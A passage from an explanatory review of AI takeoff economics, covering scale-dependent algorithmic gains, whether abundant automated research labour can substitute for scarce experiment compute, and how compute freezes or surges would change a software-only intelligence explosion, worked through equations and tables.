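| Scher | 16x or 57x | 2.1x to 30,000x across levels | catching up with known results, 2023 to 2025 |
| Mertens and colleagues | about 3.5x | none given | progress shared by all developers, 2023 to 2024 |
| Ho, 2026 | 10x | 2x to 50x | all training, a personal guess |
| Patel and Han | 1.57x | 1.49x to 1.65x | pretraining at a small, fixed scale, 2019 to 2025 |

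### How a gain can grow with scale

The lowest figure in the table comes from the only study that held the size of training runs fixed. Some improvements save a larger share of compute in large runs than in small ones, so an experiment at a fixed small scale misses most of their benefit.

Suppose that models trained with an old and a new method both score 20 points on a test when trained with $10^{16}$ FLOP. Every tenfold increase in compute adds 2 points with the old method and 3 with the new one.

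| Compute with the new method | Score | Compute the old method would need | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{16}$ | 20 | $10^{16}$ | 1x |
| $10^{18}$ | 26 | $10^{19}$ | 10x |
| $10^{20}$ | 32 | $10^{22}$ | 100x |
| $10^{22}$ | 38 | $10^{25}$ | 1,000x |

If the largest training run grows 5x a year, someone who compares each year's largest model with the old method will find that software efficiency grows 2.2x a year, even though nobody has changed the new method since its invention. If training runs stop growing, this progress stops too. Someone who looks only at the score of 26 will see a single tenfold gain and no further gains after it.

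Researchers can't detect this with most of the equations they fit to past models. In those equations, software progress reduces the compute a model needs by the same factor at every scale, so the whole 2.2x appears to come from the passage of time.

### Retraining the old methods

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for such gains by training models with old and new methods. They wanted to account for the total gain of 22,000x between 2012 and 2023 that they take from the 2024 paper, which is about 2.5x a year at a constant rate.

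The researchers began with ablation experiments, in which they swapped one part of a model for an alternative and measured how much this changed the compute needed. They used a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models, and measured its performance by its loss, a number for how badly it predicts the next piece of text. A better optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the network during training) cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.67, a better way to encode word order by 1.44, and moving a step called normalization by 1.87. The choice of learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%.

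Multiplying these savings overstates their combined effect. The individual savings from four changes to the Transformer since 2017 multiply to 3.55x, but when the team reversed all four at once, the difference was only 1.33x. The team also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a standard type of language model before 2017, and found a total saving of 7.9x. Published estimates for better data and other changes the team didn't test would raise this to 76x, which still leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

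Scaling experiments closed most of the gap. The team trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and fitted a curve to the best loss that each type reached with a given amount of compute:

$$\text{loss} = 1.9 + B\,C^{-s}$$

The 1.9 is a floor on the loss, because text is never fully predictable. $B$ is a constant for each type of network, and $s$ sets how fast the loss falls as compute $C$ grows. The Transformer's $s$ was 0.093 and the LSTM's was 0.067, so the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. It needed 7.9x less compute than the LSTM to get within 3.4 of the floor, and 29x less to get within 2.5. A Transformer with 2017-era parts had an $s$ of 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's, so the changes since 2017 save about the same share of compute at every scale.

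Gundlach and colleagues found one more gain that depends on scale, which comes from changing how developers divide a compute budget between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most of any increase on size. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and text should grow in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. Gundlach's team used published formulas to calculate that the change gives a gain of about 1.2x at $10^{20}$ FLOP and 3.7x at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. The same formula gives about 18x at $10^{24}$.

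For the 2023 budget, the curves imply that the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers saved 352x. Multiplying this by 3.7x for Chinchilla scaling and 2.6x for everything that doesn't depend on scale gives about 3,360x, or 2.1x a year. The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of this total on a logarithmic scale. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000x. The team suggests that better data, other untested changes or errors in the fitted curves could explain the gap.

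In the paper's first version, the team also estimated that software efficiency rose 21,400x from 2017 to 2025 along the historical path of growing compute, but only 155x with compute held constant at $10^{18}$ FLOP. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) converts these gains into doubling times of about 7 months with growing compute and 13 months with constant compute. Almost all of the 155x came from the switch to Transformers, so without it, progress at constant compute would have been far slower.

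The 3,360x figure is extrapolated from small experiments that ran for three days on eight older Nvidia chips. Ho points out that the first version extrapolated from at most $10^{18}$ FLOP to $10^{23}$ FLOP. Changing the difference between the two values of $s$ by 25% in either direction could put the total as low as 485x or as high as 35,860x. Few researchers have tried to scale up LSTMs, and better tuning might narrow their gap to the Transformer. Still, the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the total in every variant the team tried.

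Some changes that the team counted as independent of scale may depend on it. The team counted mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, as a constant 2x gain. Forethought cites one paper that finds a 7x gain at $10^{22}$ FLOP and another that finds 20x at $10^{20}$, and in both the gain grows with compute. It also cites evidence that filtering training data helps small models but hurts very large ones. Patel and Han suspect the same, so their 12x gain from data may shrink with scale.

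### The same history fits different explanations

The dependence on scale can go into the growth equations as one more parameter, $\gamma$ (gamma):

$$S = A\,C^{\gamma}$$

$A$ is the part of software efficiency that is the same at every scale, and it grows when researchers find better methods or data. If $\gamma$ is 0, software gains don't depend on training compute at all. The growth rates again add up:

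$$g_S = g_A + \gamma\,g_C$$

Suppose that software efficiency grew 3x a year while training compute grew 5x. Any of the following combinations reproduces that history exactly.

| $\gamma$ | Software gain per year from larger training runs | Software gain per year from new methods and data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1x | 3x |
| 0.4 | 1.9x | 1.6x |
| 0.68 | 3x | 1x |

If training runs stopped growing, only the gain in the last column could continue. Software would keep improving 3x a year in the top row and stop improving in the bottom row. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right, which economists call an identification problem. More years of the same kind of data wouldn't help, since every row would fit those too.

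The fitted curves for LSTMs and Transformers imply a $\gamma$ of 0.39 ($0.093/0.067 - 1$), close to the value in the middle row. The remaining 1.6x is close to Patel and Han's 1.57x, but this match is partly luck, because their study starts in 2019, when Transformers were already in use.

$\gamma$ also depends on which older method is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues show that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year as training runs get larger. They assume that the advantage of these models over ordinary Transformers is a constant 2x, so it doesn't grow. A forecaster who uses an old baseline could therefore project rapid software progress even if current methods were not improving.

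New methods and data may need growing compute as well, because researchers test them on chips. The earlier example assumed software progress of 3x a year, which put $r$ at 2.7 if progress depended only on research labour and at 0.6 if experiment compute contributed equally. If only 1.6x came from research, those figures would fall to 1.2 and 0.3. If progress were 10x a year, as Ho guesses, and none of it depended on scale, they would rise to 5.7 and 1.3. Ho makes both corrections qualitatively and concludes that a software-only takeoff is less likely than he used to think, though still possible.

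Recent models are evidence against the bottom row of the table, since GPT-5 and most of the other best models after GPT-4 improved without much larger training runs. Much of the improvement came from training models to reason step by step, which Ho and a colleague estimate helped as much as about 10x more compute on some benchmarks. But this training seems to work poorly on small models, so it may have become useful only because earlier growth in compute had made models large enough. The compute companies used for experiments also kept growing, so we can't tell from these years whether research would have gone as well without that growth.

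### Do small experiments carry over?

People who expect software to improve without more compute can reply that researchers find many improvements in small experiments and then use them in large models. The ablation results partly support this. The changes to the Transformer since 2017 saved about the same share of compute at every size, so small experiments would have measured their benefit correctly. The Transformer itself was already 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM in a tiny test. A team with few chips could have discovered the Transformer, but would have underestimated how useful it would become.

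Better data may be even easier to find this way. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in response to Patel and Han's results that many past improvements in data are ones that automated researchers could find by training models on different datasets and comparing them. If so, abundant AI labour could speed up the larger of the two gains Patel and Han measured.

This reply fits the largest algorithmic gains less well. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a team at the University of Chicago's XLab, reviewed past advances and found that the most important ones needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. The benefit of Chinchilla scaling, for example, is barely visible at $10^{20}$ FLOP. Small tests can also mislead researchers. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large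 scale."

A software-only takeoff, however, would start with large amounts of compute. A company with enough chips for a run of $10^{27}$ FLOP would still have them if its stock stopped growing, and it could use a new method at that scale immediately. If the method's advantage grew with scale, the company would gain much more than the inventors of the Transformer did in 2017. Forethought concludes that scale-dependent gains could make a software-only takeoff either less or more likely. Readers disagreed in the same way in *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a forum discussion of the paper's first version. One thought that progress would be slow without more hardware. Another asked what would happen after a third such discovery, if two had produced 91% of the gains (that version's figure). Two discoveries in a decade are too few to estimate how often AI researchers would make another.

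### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The most direct way to estimate $\gamma$ would be to train models with old methods at a larger scale. If a 2019 recipe falls behind a modern one by the same factor at $10^{22}$ FLOP as at $10^{19}$, the gains don't depend on scale, at least in that range. A run of $10^{22}$ FLOP takes several thousand H100-hours, which many research groups can afford. Ho reports that Gundlach and colleagues kept their experiments so small because they were short of compute. Post-training would be harder to test, because companies publish little about how much compute they use for it and its results also depend on every earlier stage of training.

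Larger scaling experiments would not show how much researchers depend on experiment compute. Developers with little compute are an imperfect test, because they can distil the leaders' models and copy published methods, so their progress partly reflects other companies' compute. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated $r$ from historical data in three areas of AI, but got ranges that span 1, and they argue for experiments instead. A company could give similar research teams different amounts of compute for several months and compare the improvements they find. It could then test those improvements in a large model, since some that look good in small runs would fail at larger scale.

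## Whether more research labour can make up for scarce compute

Suppose a company with a thousand researchers gains a million automated ones, each as good as its best employee, but no extra chips for experiments. How much faster does its software improve? A million is plausible. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that one leading developer's current compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once AI systems do expert-level research at roughly today's running costs. The automated researchers need chips too, so the question assumes that the company takes those chips from other uses, such as serving customers.

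The research production equation given at the start sets no limit on how much extra labour can speed up progress. If the return to labour is 0.5, a thousand times the labour makes progress about 32 times as fast, and a million times the labour makes it 1,000 times as fast. Sceptics of a software-only takeoff think there is a limit, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Economists have a standard formula that allows for such a limit.

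### A ceiling on the speed-up

The formula has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

$$Y = \left[a K^{\rho} + (1-a) L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

- $Y$ is the pace of software progress, as a multiple of today's pace.
- $K$ is experiment compute and $L$ is research labour, also as multiples of today's amounts. All three start at 1.
- $a$ is the weight of compute, between 0 and 1. Starting from today's mix, 1% more compute raises $Y$ by about $a$%.
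- $\rho$ (rho) sets how easily one input can replace the other. At 1 they are perfect substitutes. As $\rho$ approaches 0, the formula turns into $K^{a}L^{1-a}$, which has the same form as the earlier equation. Below 0 the inputs are complements, and a shortage of either one holds back the other.

The elasticity of substitution is $\sigma = 1/(1-\rho)$. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, a company that minimises its costs will use about $\sigma$% more compute per researcher.

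When $\rho$ is negative, $L^{\rho}$ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, leaving only the compute term. The pace therefore can't exceed $a^{1/\rho}K$. With equal weights and compute fixed at 1, this limit is $0.5^{1/\rho}$.

| $\rho$ | Elasticity $\sigma$ | Speed-up from 1,000 times the labour | Speed-up from unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2x | 2x |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.8x | 4x |
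| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9x | 5.7x |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10x | 32x |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18x | 1,024x |
| 0 | 1 | 32x | no limit |

So the company with a million automated researchers could make progress twice or 32 times as fast, depending on a number that nobody has measured well.

The weights matter almost as much. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that if a company minimises its costs, an input's weight at today's mix equals its share of the research budget. Equal weights therefore imply equal spending on researchers and experiment compute. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives a guess of 59% to 75% for compute's share of research spending at the leading companies. If compute's weight is two thirds, the ceiling falls from 32x to 7.6x for $\rho = -0.2$, and from 4x to 2.25x for $\rho = -0.5$.

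Even a low ceiling would allow a burst of fast progress. At 32 times today's pace, a company would get through a year's progress in eleven days. But ideas get harder to find, so a company stuck at its ceiling slows down again. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu work out when progress would keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. If $\sigma$ is above 1, the feedback strength $r$ has to exceed 1, which is the familiar condition. If $\sigma$ is exactly 1, $r$ multiplied by labour's weight has to exceed 1. If $\sigma$ is below 1, progress accelerates indefinitely only if each discovery makes the next one easier. If discoveries did get easier in this way, human researchers alone could have set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

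Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of $r$ lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that at those values, with no other bottleneck, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. But if $\sigma$ is 1 and labour's weight is one third, these estimates fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, and the takeoff fades.

### Estimates from factories and from AI companies

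Epoch AI had no measurement from AI research, so it used one from manufacturing. Oberfield and Raval had estimated that the elasticity between labour and capital in American factories is about 0.7, which corresponds to a ceiling of 5x or 6x. Epoch AI argued that at this elasticity, a software-only takeoff would fizzle out before software became ten times as efficient. Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that he wasn't sure where the tenfold figure came from. The figure is about right if $\phi$, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, is 0.75 as in the earlier example, because a company at the ceiling would then be back to today's pace after roughly a tenfold gain in efficiency.

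Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research itself, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 that they pieced together from public sources. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in those years. If the companies minimised their costs, $\sigma$ can be estimated from how much they shifted towards compute.

| Quantity | What they used | Main weakness |
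|---|---|---|
| Research labour | Headcounts from PitchBook, a business database | Includes staff who do no research |
| Wages | Accounts of DeepMind and OpenAI, with gaps filled from job postings and salary websites | Many figures are estimates |
| Price of compute | Cloud rental prices per operation | The mix of chips at each company is partly a guess |
| Training compute | Epoch AI's list of notable models, added up by year | A year without a major release copies the year before |
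| Research compute | One third of training compute, at every company in every year | The ratio comes from one news report about OpenAI in 2024 |

In the baseline version, the estimate of $\sigma$ was 2.58, so compute and labour are strong substitutes and fixed compute puts no ceiling on how much extra labour can speed up research. In the second version, Whitfill and Wu replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, measured as research compute divided by training compute. The estimate fell to −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If $\sigma$ is zero, extra researchers contribute nothing unless the company can also run more near-frontier experiments.

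Both versions cover the same companies but measure the price of compute differently. One uses the price of a single operation, which fell. Companies bought so many more operations that compute took a growing share of their spending, which suggests that it was replacing labour. The other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages because training runs grew faster than the price of an operation fell. Companies kept paying for these experiments anyway, which suggests that they couldn't do without them.

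The second estimate is weaker than it looks. Research compute is always a third of training compute in these data, so the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The ratio is also doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments, nine times as much as went to final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, reach a similar conclusion from figures that two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed when they went public. If the ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, the estimate would not be affected, because the method relies only on changes, but nobody knows whether the true ratio stayed constant for a decade.

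The baseline estimate is also uncertain. It stays between 2.3 and 2.8 when Whitfill and Wu use only DeepMind's data, leave out 2024 or use local wages to correct for some kinds of bias. It drops to 1.49 when they use only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they measure the price of compute differently. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, so it implies a ceiling on progress, which the baseline does not. With equal weights that ceiling is around 300x, far above the factory figure. They also caution that they have only 27 observations from four companies, and that most of the variation comes from a single trend, the growth of training compute. In their 2026 paper with Cunningham, they describe these findings as inconclusive.

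### Getting more out of each experiment

Davidson's main objection to the factory figure is that AI companies have many more ways to save compute than factories have to save machinery. Saving compute raises the ceiling, $a^{1/\rho}K$, which adding more programmers doesn't do. If researchers learn three times as much from each chip-hour, the ceiling triples, just as it would if $K$ tripled.

Automated researchers could first cut waste by checking code for bugs before a run, stopping failing experiments early and making every program use the chips better. These gains are limited. If bugs waste a quarter of experiment compute (an invented figure), eliminating them would increase useful compute by a third. In a similar example from Cunningham and colleagues, the low-level programs that run on the chips are already at 50% of their possible efficiency, so even perfect programs would only double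 it.

Choosing better experiments, which takes research taste, could save much more. Forethought reports a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best employee instead of its median one. Studies of factories can't capture this because they measure the effect of more workers, not better ones. If the whole sixfold gain came from better experiments, a ceiling of 32x would rise to 192x. But sixfold is only the median of eight guesses, and some of the gain would presumably come from faster or better coding, which doesn't raise the ceiling.

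There is some evidence that AI systems are acquiring research taste. Cunningham and colleagues cite a test in which Anthropic compared its models' decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. But a win rate doesn't measure how much compute the better decisions save, because a model could win most comparisons by a small margin and still need nearly as many experiments as the humans would.

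Another way to estimate the ceiling is to ask what researchers could do with unlimited help. From conversations with AI researchers and his own list of ways to save compute, Davidson finds a ceiling below 10x implausible and one below 30x somewhat implausible, so he thinks $\rho$ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. The *AI 2027* team also asked researchers how much faster their work would go with many AI helpers and the same compute. According to Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, they mostly answered "somewhat faster". That is hard to reconcile with a 30x ceiling, unless they imagined much weaker helpers than Davidson did. The *AI 2027* team expects small speed-ups to compound as AI improves, but compounding can't raise the total speed-up past a ceiling unless the improvements also make experiments use less compute or yield more information.

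Davidson adds that a company needs only one way to improve AI without large experiments, such as improving the tools around a model or having the model generate its own training data. This argument holds if the methods are alternatives, but if a company needs several of them at once, the slowest one limits its progress. Cunningham and colleagues consider an AI system that depends on two processes, where the total compute needed is the sum of what each uses. If both use the same amount today and AI can make only one of them more efficient, the total can never fall by more than half.

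### How far old data can take the formula

Davidson also doubts that any elasticity from past data can describe a takeoff. In typical studies, the ratio of labour to capital varies by only about a factor of two, but in a takeoff it could grow a thousandfold or more. The formula supports his doubt. With equal weights, doubling labour alone speeds up progress by 1.41x if $\rho$ is 0 and by 1.40x if $\rho$ is −0.2. A study would have to detect that difference to determine whether adding labour alone could speed up progress without limit ($\rho$ = 0) or by at most 32x ($\rho$ = −0.2).

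This argument doesn't favour either side, since the true ceiling could also be lower than the formula predicts. But Davidson has a reason to expect it to be higher. Studies that follow an economy for longer tend to find higher elasticities, and the economist Charles Jones has suggested that businesses gradually invent new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise AI research within days or weeks. But they would still have to wait for results, and Chan and colleagues note that a frontier training run can take three months or more. Ho and Whitfill criticise the simple research equation on similar grounds, since it implies that an infinite number of researchers could make infinite progress in five minutes.

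Davidson concludes that compute probably won't prevent the early stages of a software-only takeoff, because values of $\rho$ between −0.2 and 0 give similar results until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But the formula suggests that the results differ substantially before then. With 1,000 times the labour, progress is 10 times as fast if $\rho = -0.2$ and 32 times as fast if $\rho = 0$. With 100,000 times the labour, it is 20 and 316 times as fast, respectively. An earlier report that Davidson wrote with Daniel Eth assumed that $\rho$ was 0, so he has moved towards the sceptics' view. He tentatively estimates a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute grows at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

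### Do experiments have to grow with the frontier?

The strongest reply to the compute bottleneck argument is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Software progress therefore increases both inputs in the CES formula, the AI workforce and the number of experiments, and doubling both doubles the pace of progress whatever $\rho$ is. Scarce compute still limits how much the first large influx of automated researchers can speed up progress, but every later improvement in software raises that limit, and an $r$ above 1 is again enough for progress to accelerate.

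Sceptics answer that researchers learn the most from experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Suppose a company can run 100 experiments a month, each with 1% of the compute of its largest run, and its software then becomes ten times as efficient. It can now run 1,000 experiments a month at the old level of capability, which helps if those experiments are still informative. But if each experiment has to use 1% of the largest run's compute, the company can still run only 100, because better software makes the large run and the small ones more capable by the same factor. Whitfill and Wu assume in their second estimate that experiments have to keep growing with the largest run.

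Forethought gives two reasons to doubt that scarce compute would hold research back. The first is that researchers might learn to extrapolate from smaller and smaller experiments. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already predict some results from very small runs, and that more research could improve such predictions. The main evidence against this is the gains that grow with scale, described in the previous section. Abundant labour could help, since working out which small tests predict large results is a research problem, but checking the predictions would take some large runs.

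The other reason comes from the past ten years, in which training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can now run fewer near-frontier experiments. If those experiments were essential, Davidson argues, software progress should have slowed.

But companies run experiments on their own chips, and the leading companies' share of the world's chips has grown. OpenAI's total compute grew about 16-fold over 2024 and 2025, while most of the best models still used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Serving users took a growing share of OpenAI's chips, but OpenAI could probably still run more near-frontier experiments in 2025 than in 2023. The continued progress in those years is therefore weak evidence that companies can advance without near-frontier experiments.

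Chan and colleagues, who include several academics as well as researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, call the evidence on compute mixed. They think the limited data suggest that a software-only takeoff isn't possible if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow, but that it's unclear whether experiments need this.

### What companies could measure

The most informative new figure comes from OpenAI, which reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI systems for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must therefore have been at most 1% at the start. OpenAI could have used those chips for experiments, so if it allocates compute sensibly, the extra coding labour was worth more to it than the experiments it gave up. This implies that labour and experiment compute were not perfect complements at that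 point, but it doesn't show how much a further hundredfold increase in labour would help. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much any company spends on running AI systems for research, and this is one of the figures they ask companies to publish.

Forecasters can't easily add the bottleneck to their models without such data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) notes that experiment compute could be a strong complement to research labour, but leaves a full account of compute's role to future work.

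Cunningham and colleagues suggest three ways to measure the elasticity. The most expensive is to run the experiment with research teams described in the previous section, but randomise labour as well as compute. The same experiment would cost less with AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much faster they would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers could show which input is scarcer today, but measuring the elasticity would require telling a speed-up of 1.40x from one of 1.41x, which no manager can do.

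An experiment with AI labour could test much larger changes. With equal weights, a team with a hundred times the labour and the same chips would go 10 times as fast if $\rho$ is 0, 6 times as fast if it is −0.2, and 3.3 times as fast if it is −0.5. Duplicated work could also slow such a team, so the company would need to give some teams more compute as well, to see whether a shortage of chips was slowing them.

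## What a stall or surge in compute does to a takeoff

If AI companies got no new chips for a year, their researchers could still try ideas on the chips the companies already own. How much progress they would lose depends on whether humans or AI systems do the research. Human researchers would wait longer for experiments and do without larger training runs. A company with automated researchers would have the same problems, and it also couldn't add researchers, because they run on chips.

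### While people do the research

Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker work out the human case in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Their model has two equations. In the notation used so far, with $H$ for the time horizon, they are:

$$H = F(S \times C) \qquad\qquad g_S = \theta K^{\beta} S^{-\phi}$$

The time horizon is a smooth function $F$ of effective compute. The research production equation here leaves out labour, so software progress depends only on experiment compute and on how hard ideas have become to find.

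To pin down $F$, they use two observations. Time horizons grew at a steady rate from 2019 to 2025, doubling about every seven months, and OpenAI's R&D compute also grew at a roughly steady rate. Steady growth in effective compute produces steady growth in the time horizon only if $F$ is a power law, $H \propto (SC)^{\eta}$. Here $\eta$ (eta) is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more effective compute. Software growth settles at $(\beta/\phi)\,g_K$, and if training compute and experiment compute grow at the same rate, then

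$$g_H = \eta\left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\phi}\right) g_K$$

Everything in front of $g_K$ is constant, so the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. If compute grew half as fast, the time horizon would double every fourteen months instead of every seven.

If the power law holds, models that share the same algorithms and differ only in training compute should lie on a straight line when we plot log time horizon against log compute, and the slope should be the same for every model family. The researchers tested this on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families that come in several sizes. They inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores and measured Llama's directly, though less carefully than usual. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark.

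The fit flattened at the top, possibly because Llama's developers trained every model size on the same text, which made the balance between model size and data better for some sizes than others. Correcting for this with the Chinchilla formula raised the figure to 95%. The estimated $\eta$ is about 0.45, so ten times the effective compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long.

This check supports only half of the model. It can't test the other half, the assumption that developers need growing compute to find better algorithms, because algorithms don't change within a family. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker call that assumption contestable. The assumption also rules out a software-only takeoff from the start, because in their equation no amount of extra labour, human or AI, speeds up research. Their forecast applies only while compute is the main limit on research, or until a software-only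 takeoff begins, so it can't be evidence that such a takeoff won't happen.

Adding human researchers to the equation reduces the effect of a compute slowdown only modestly. An appendix gives labour two thirds of the weight in research and assumes that OpenAI's staff grows 1.6x a year whatever happens to compute. Halving compute growth then cuts time horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Staff may be growing faster, since Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of 2x to 3x a year for leading companies. With staff growing 2.5x a year and compute 4x, the same formula gives a cut of 38%. Compute still has the larger effect because it also raises the time horizon directly, through larger training runs.

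### Seven years' delay for one milestone

To turn the formula into a forecast, Whitfill and his co-authors used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that the amount of compute a dollar buys would keep growing at its 2018 to 2025 rate. In the resulting projection, compute grows at about its old pace until 2028 and then more slowly.

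With the slowdown, AI that completes one-month tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years late. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. For example, if growth halved at the start of 2028, a milestone due one year later would slip by one year, and one due four years later would slip by four.

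The delays would be longer if the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real. When the researchers let returns to compute diminish, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven. The fit was also slightly better (97%), though a more flexible curve nearly always fits better. They call the whole scenario mainly illustrative, which seems right, since it depends on one company's year-old spending projections.

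The proportional rule also describes only where growth ends up after a change. If compute stopped growing, the rule implies that the time horizon would stop growing too. But in the equation behind the rule, software would keep improving, though more and more slowly. With $\phi = 1$ and software efficiency tripling each year before the freeze, efficiency would still be growing 1.7x a year twelve months after it. The researchers acknowledge that their results hold only in the long run. They estimate that growth normally gets halfway to its new rate within months, but this takes longer when compute grows slowly.

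### Once AI systems do the research

Automation makes research more sensitive to a shortage of chips. In the discussion of his forum post with Mallen, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that AI researchers would work about 2.5 times more slowly with a tenth of the compute. This corresponds to a $\beta$ of 0.4, and he gives labour the remaining 0.6. But if the researchers are themselves AI systems, a company that loses nine tenths of its chips also loses nine tenths of its workforce. The two effects multiply, so research becomes ten times slower.

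We can put this into the research equation by setting $L = S \times K$, so that the AI workforce grows with both software efficiency and compute. $K$ now stands for the company's total compute, divided between uses in fixed proportions:

$$g_S = \theta\,K^{\alpha+\beta}\,S^{\alpha-\phi}$$

What happens next depends on whether $\alpha$, the return to labour, is larger than $\phi$, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. The numbers below are illustrations that assume $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$, not estimates.

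If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\phi$, software progress can't keep up its pace without more chips. When compute grows steadily, software growth settles at

$$g_S = \frac{(\alpha+\beta)\,g_K}{\phi-\alpha}$$

That is $2g_K$ if $\phi = 1$ and $10g_K$ if $\phi = 0.6$. With compute growing 4x a year, software efficiency would eventually grow 16x a year in the first case and about a million-fold a year in the second. Software would surely reach some limit before it got to the second rate. But in both cases software growth is proportional to compute growth, as it is in the model without labour. A company could see its software improve very fast and conclude that its AI systems were driving the progress by themselves, yet find that progress slowed when its compute stopped growing.

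If $\alpha$ is larger than $\phi$, progress accelerates even on a fixed stock of chips. Under the equation, software efficiency becomes infinite after

$$T = \frac{1}{(\alpha-\phi)\,g_0} \text{ years}$$

where $g_0$ is the growth rate at the start. With $\phi = 0.4$ and $g_0 = 2$ (about 7.4x a year), $T$ is five years. With half the compute, $g_0$ is 1 and $T$ is ten years. A loss of chips matters less if it comes later. If the company loses half its compute after three years, the remaining two years become four, and the total rises from five to seven.

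A software-only takeoff can happen without more compute, but more compute makes it much faster. The five years would shrink to about 2.2 if compute doubled every year, and to 1.5 if it quadrupled. The next table gives the time for software to become 1,000 times as efficient, starting from $g_0 = 2$ in every case. If software efficiency grew at the commonly quoted rate of 3x a year, that much progress would take a little over six years.

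| $\phi$ | Compute frozen | Compute doubles yearly | Compute quadruples yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (accelerates by itself) | 2.5 years | 1.4 years | 1.1 years |
| 0.6 | 5.0 years | 2.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 1 | 31 years | 4.5 years | 2.7 years |

The three rows are within about a year and a half of each other if compute quadruples every year, but 28 years apart if it is frozen. A forecaster therefore needs a good estimate of $\phi$ if they expect compute to stall, but not if they expect it to keep growing fast. For the same reason, a fast takeoff while compute was growing would be weak evidence about whether it could continue without new chips.

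### Short and long freezes

If compute freezes at a time when software is growing at the rate $g_0$, its growth rate $t$ years later is

$$g_S(t) = \frac{g_0}{1+(\phi-\alpha)\,g_0\,t}$$

If compute freezes when the growth rate is $g_0 = 2$, the rate after three months would be 1.6 with $\phi = 1$, 1.9 with $\phi = 0.6$ and 2.1 with $\phi = 0.4$. These would be hard to tell apart in noisy data. After one year, the rates would be 1.0, 1.67 and 2.5. After five years, the rate would have fallen to 0.33 with $\phi = 1$ and 1.0 with $\phi = 0.6$, but with $\phi = 0.4$ it would have reached infinity in the equation.

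Even in the slowest of these cases, software improves considerably for a while. During the first frozen year, it becomes 4 times as efficient if $\phi = 1$, compared with 7.4 times if it had kept its starting pace. So a short freeze would not stop a takeoff that was already fast. Its growth rate would halve, but it could still be faster than any rate people achieved without AI.

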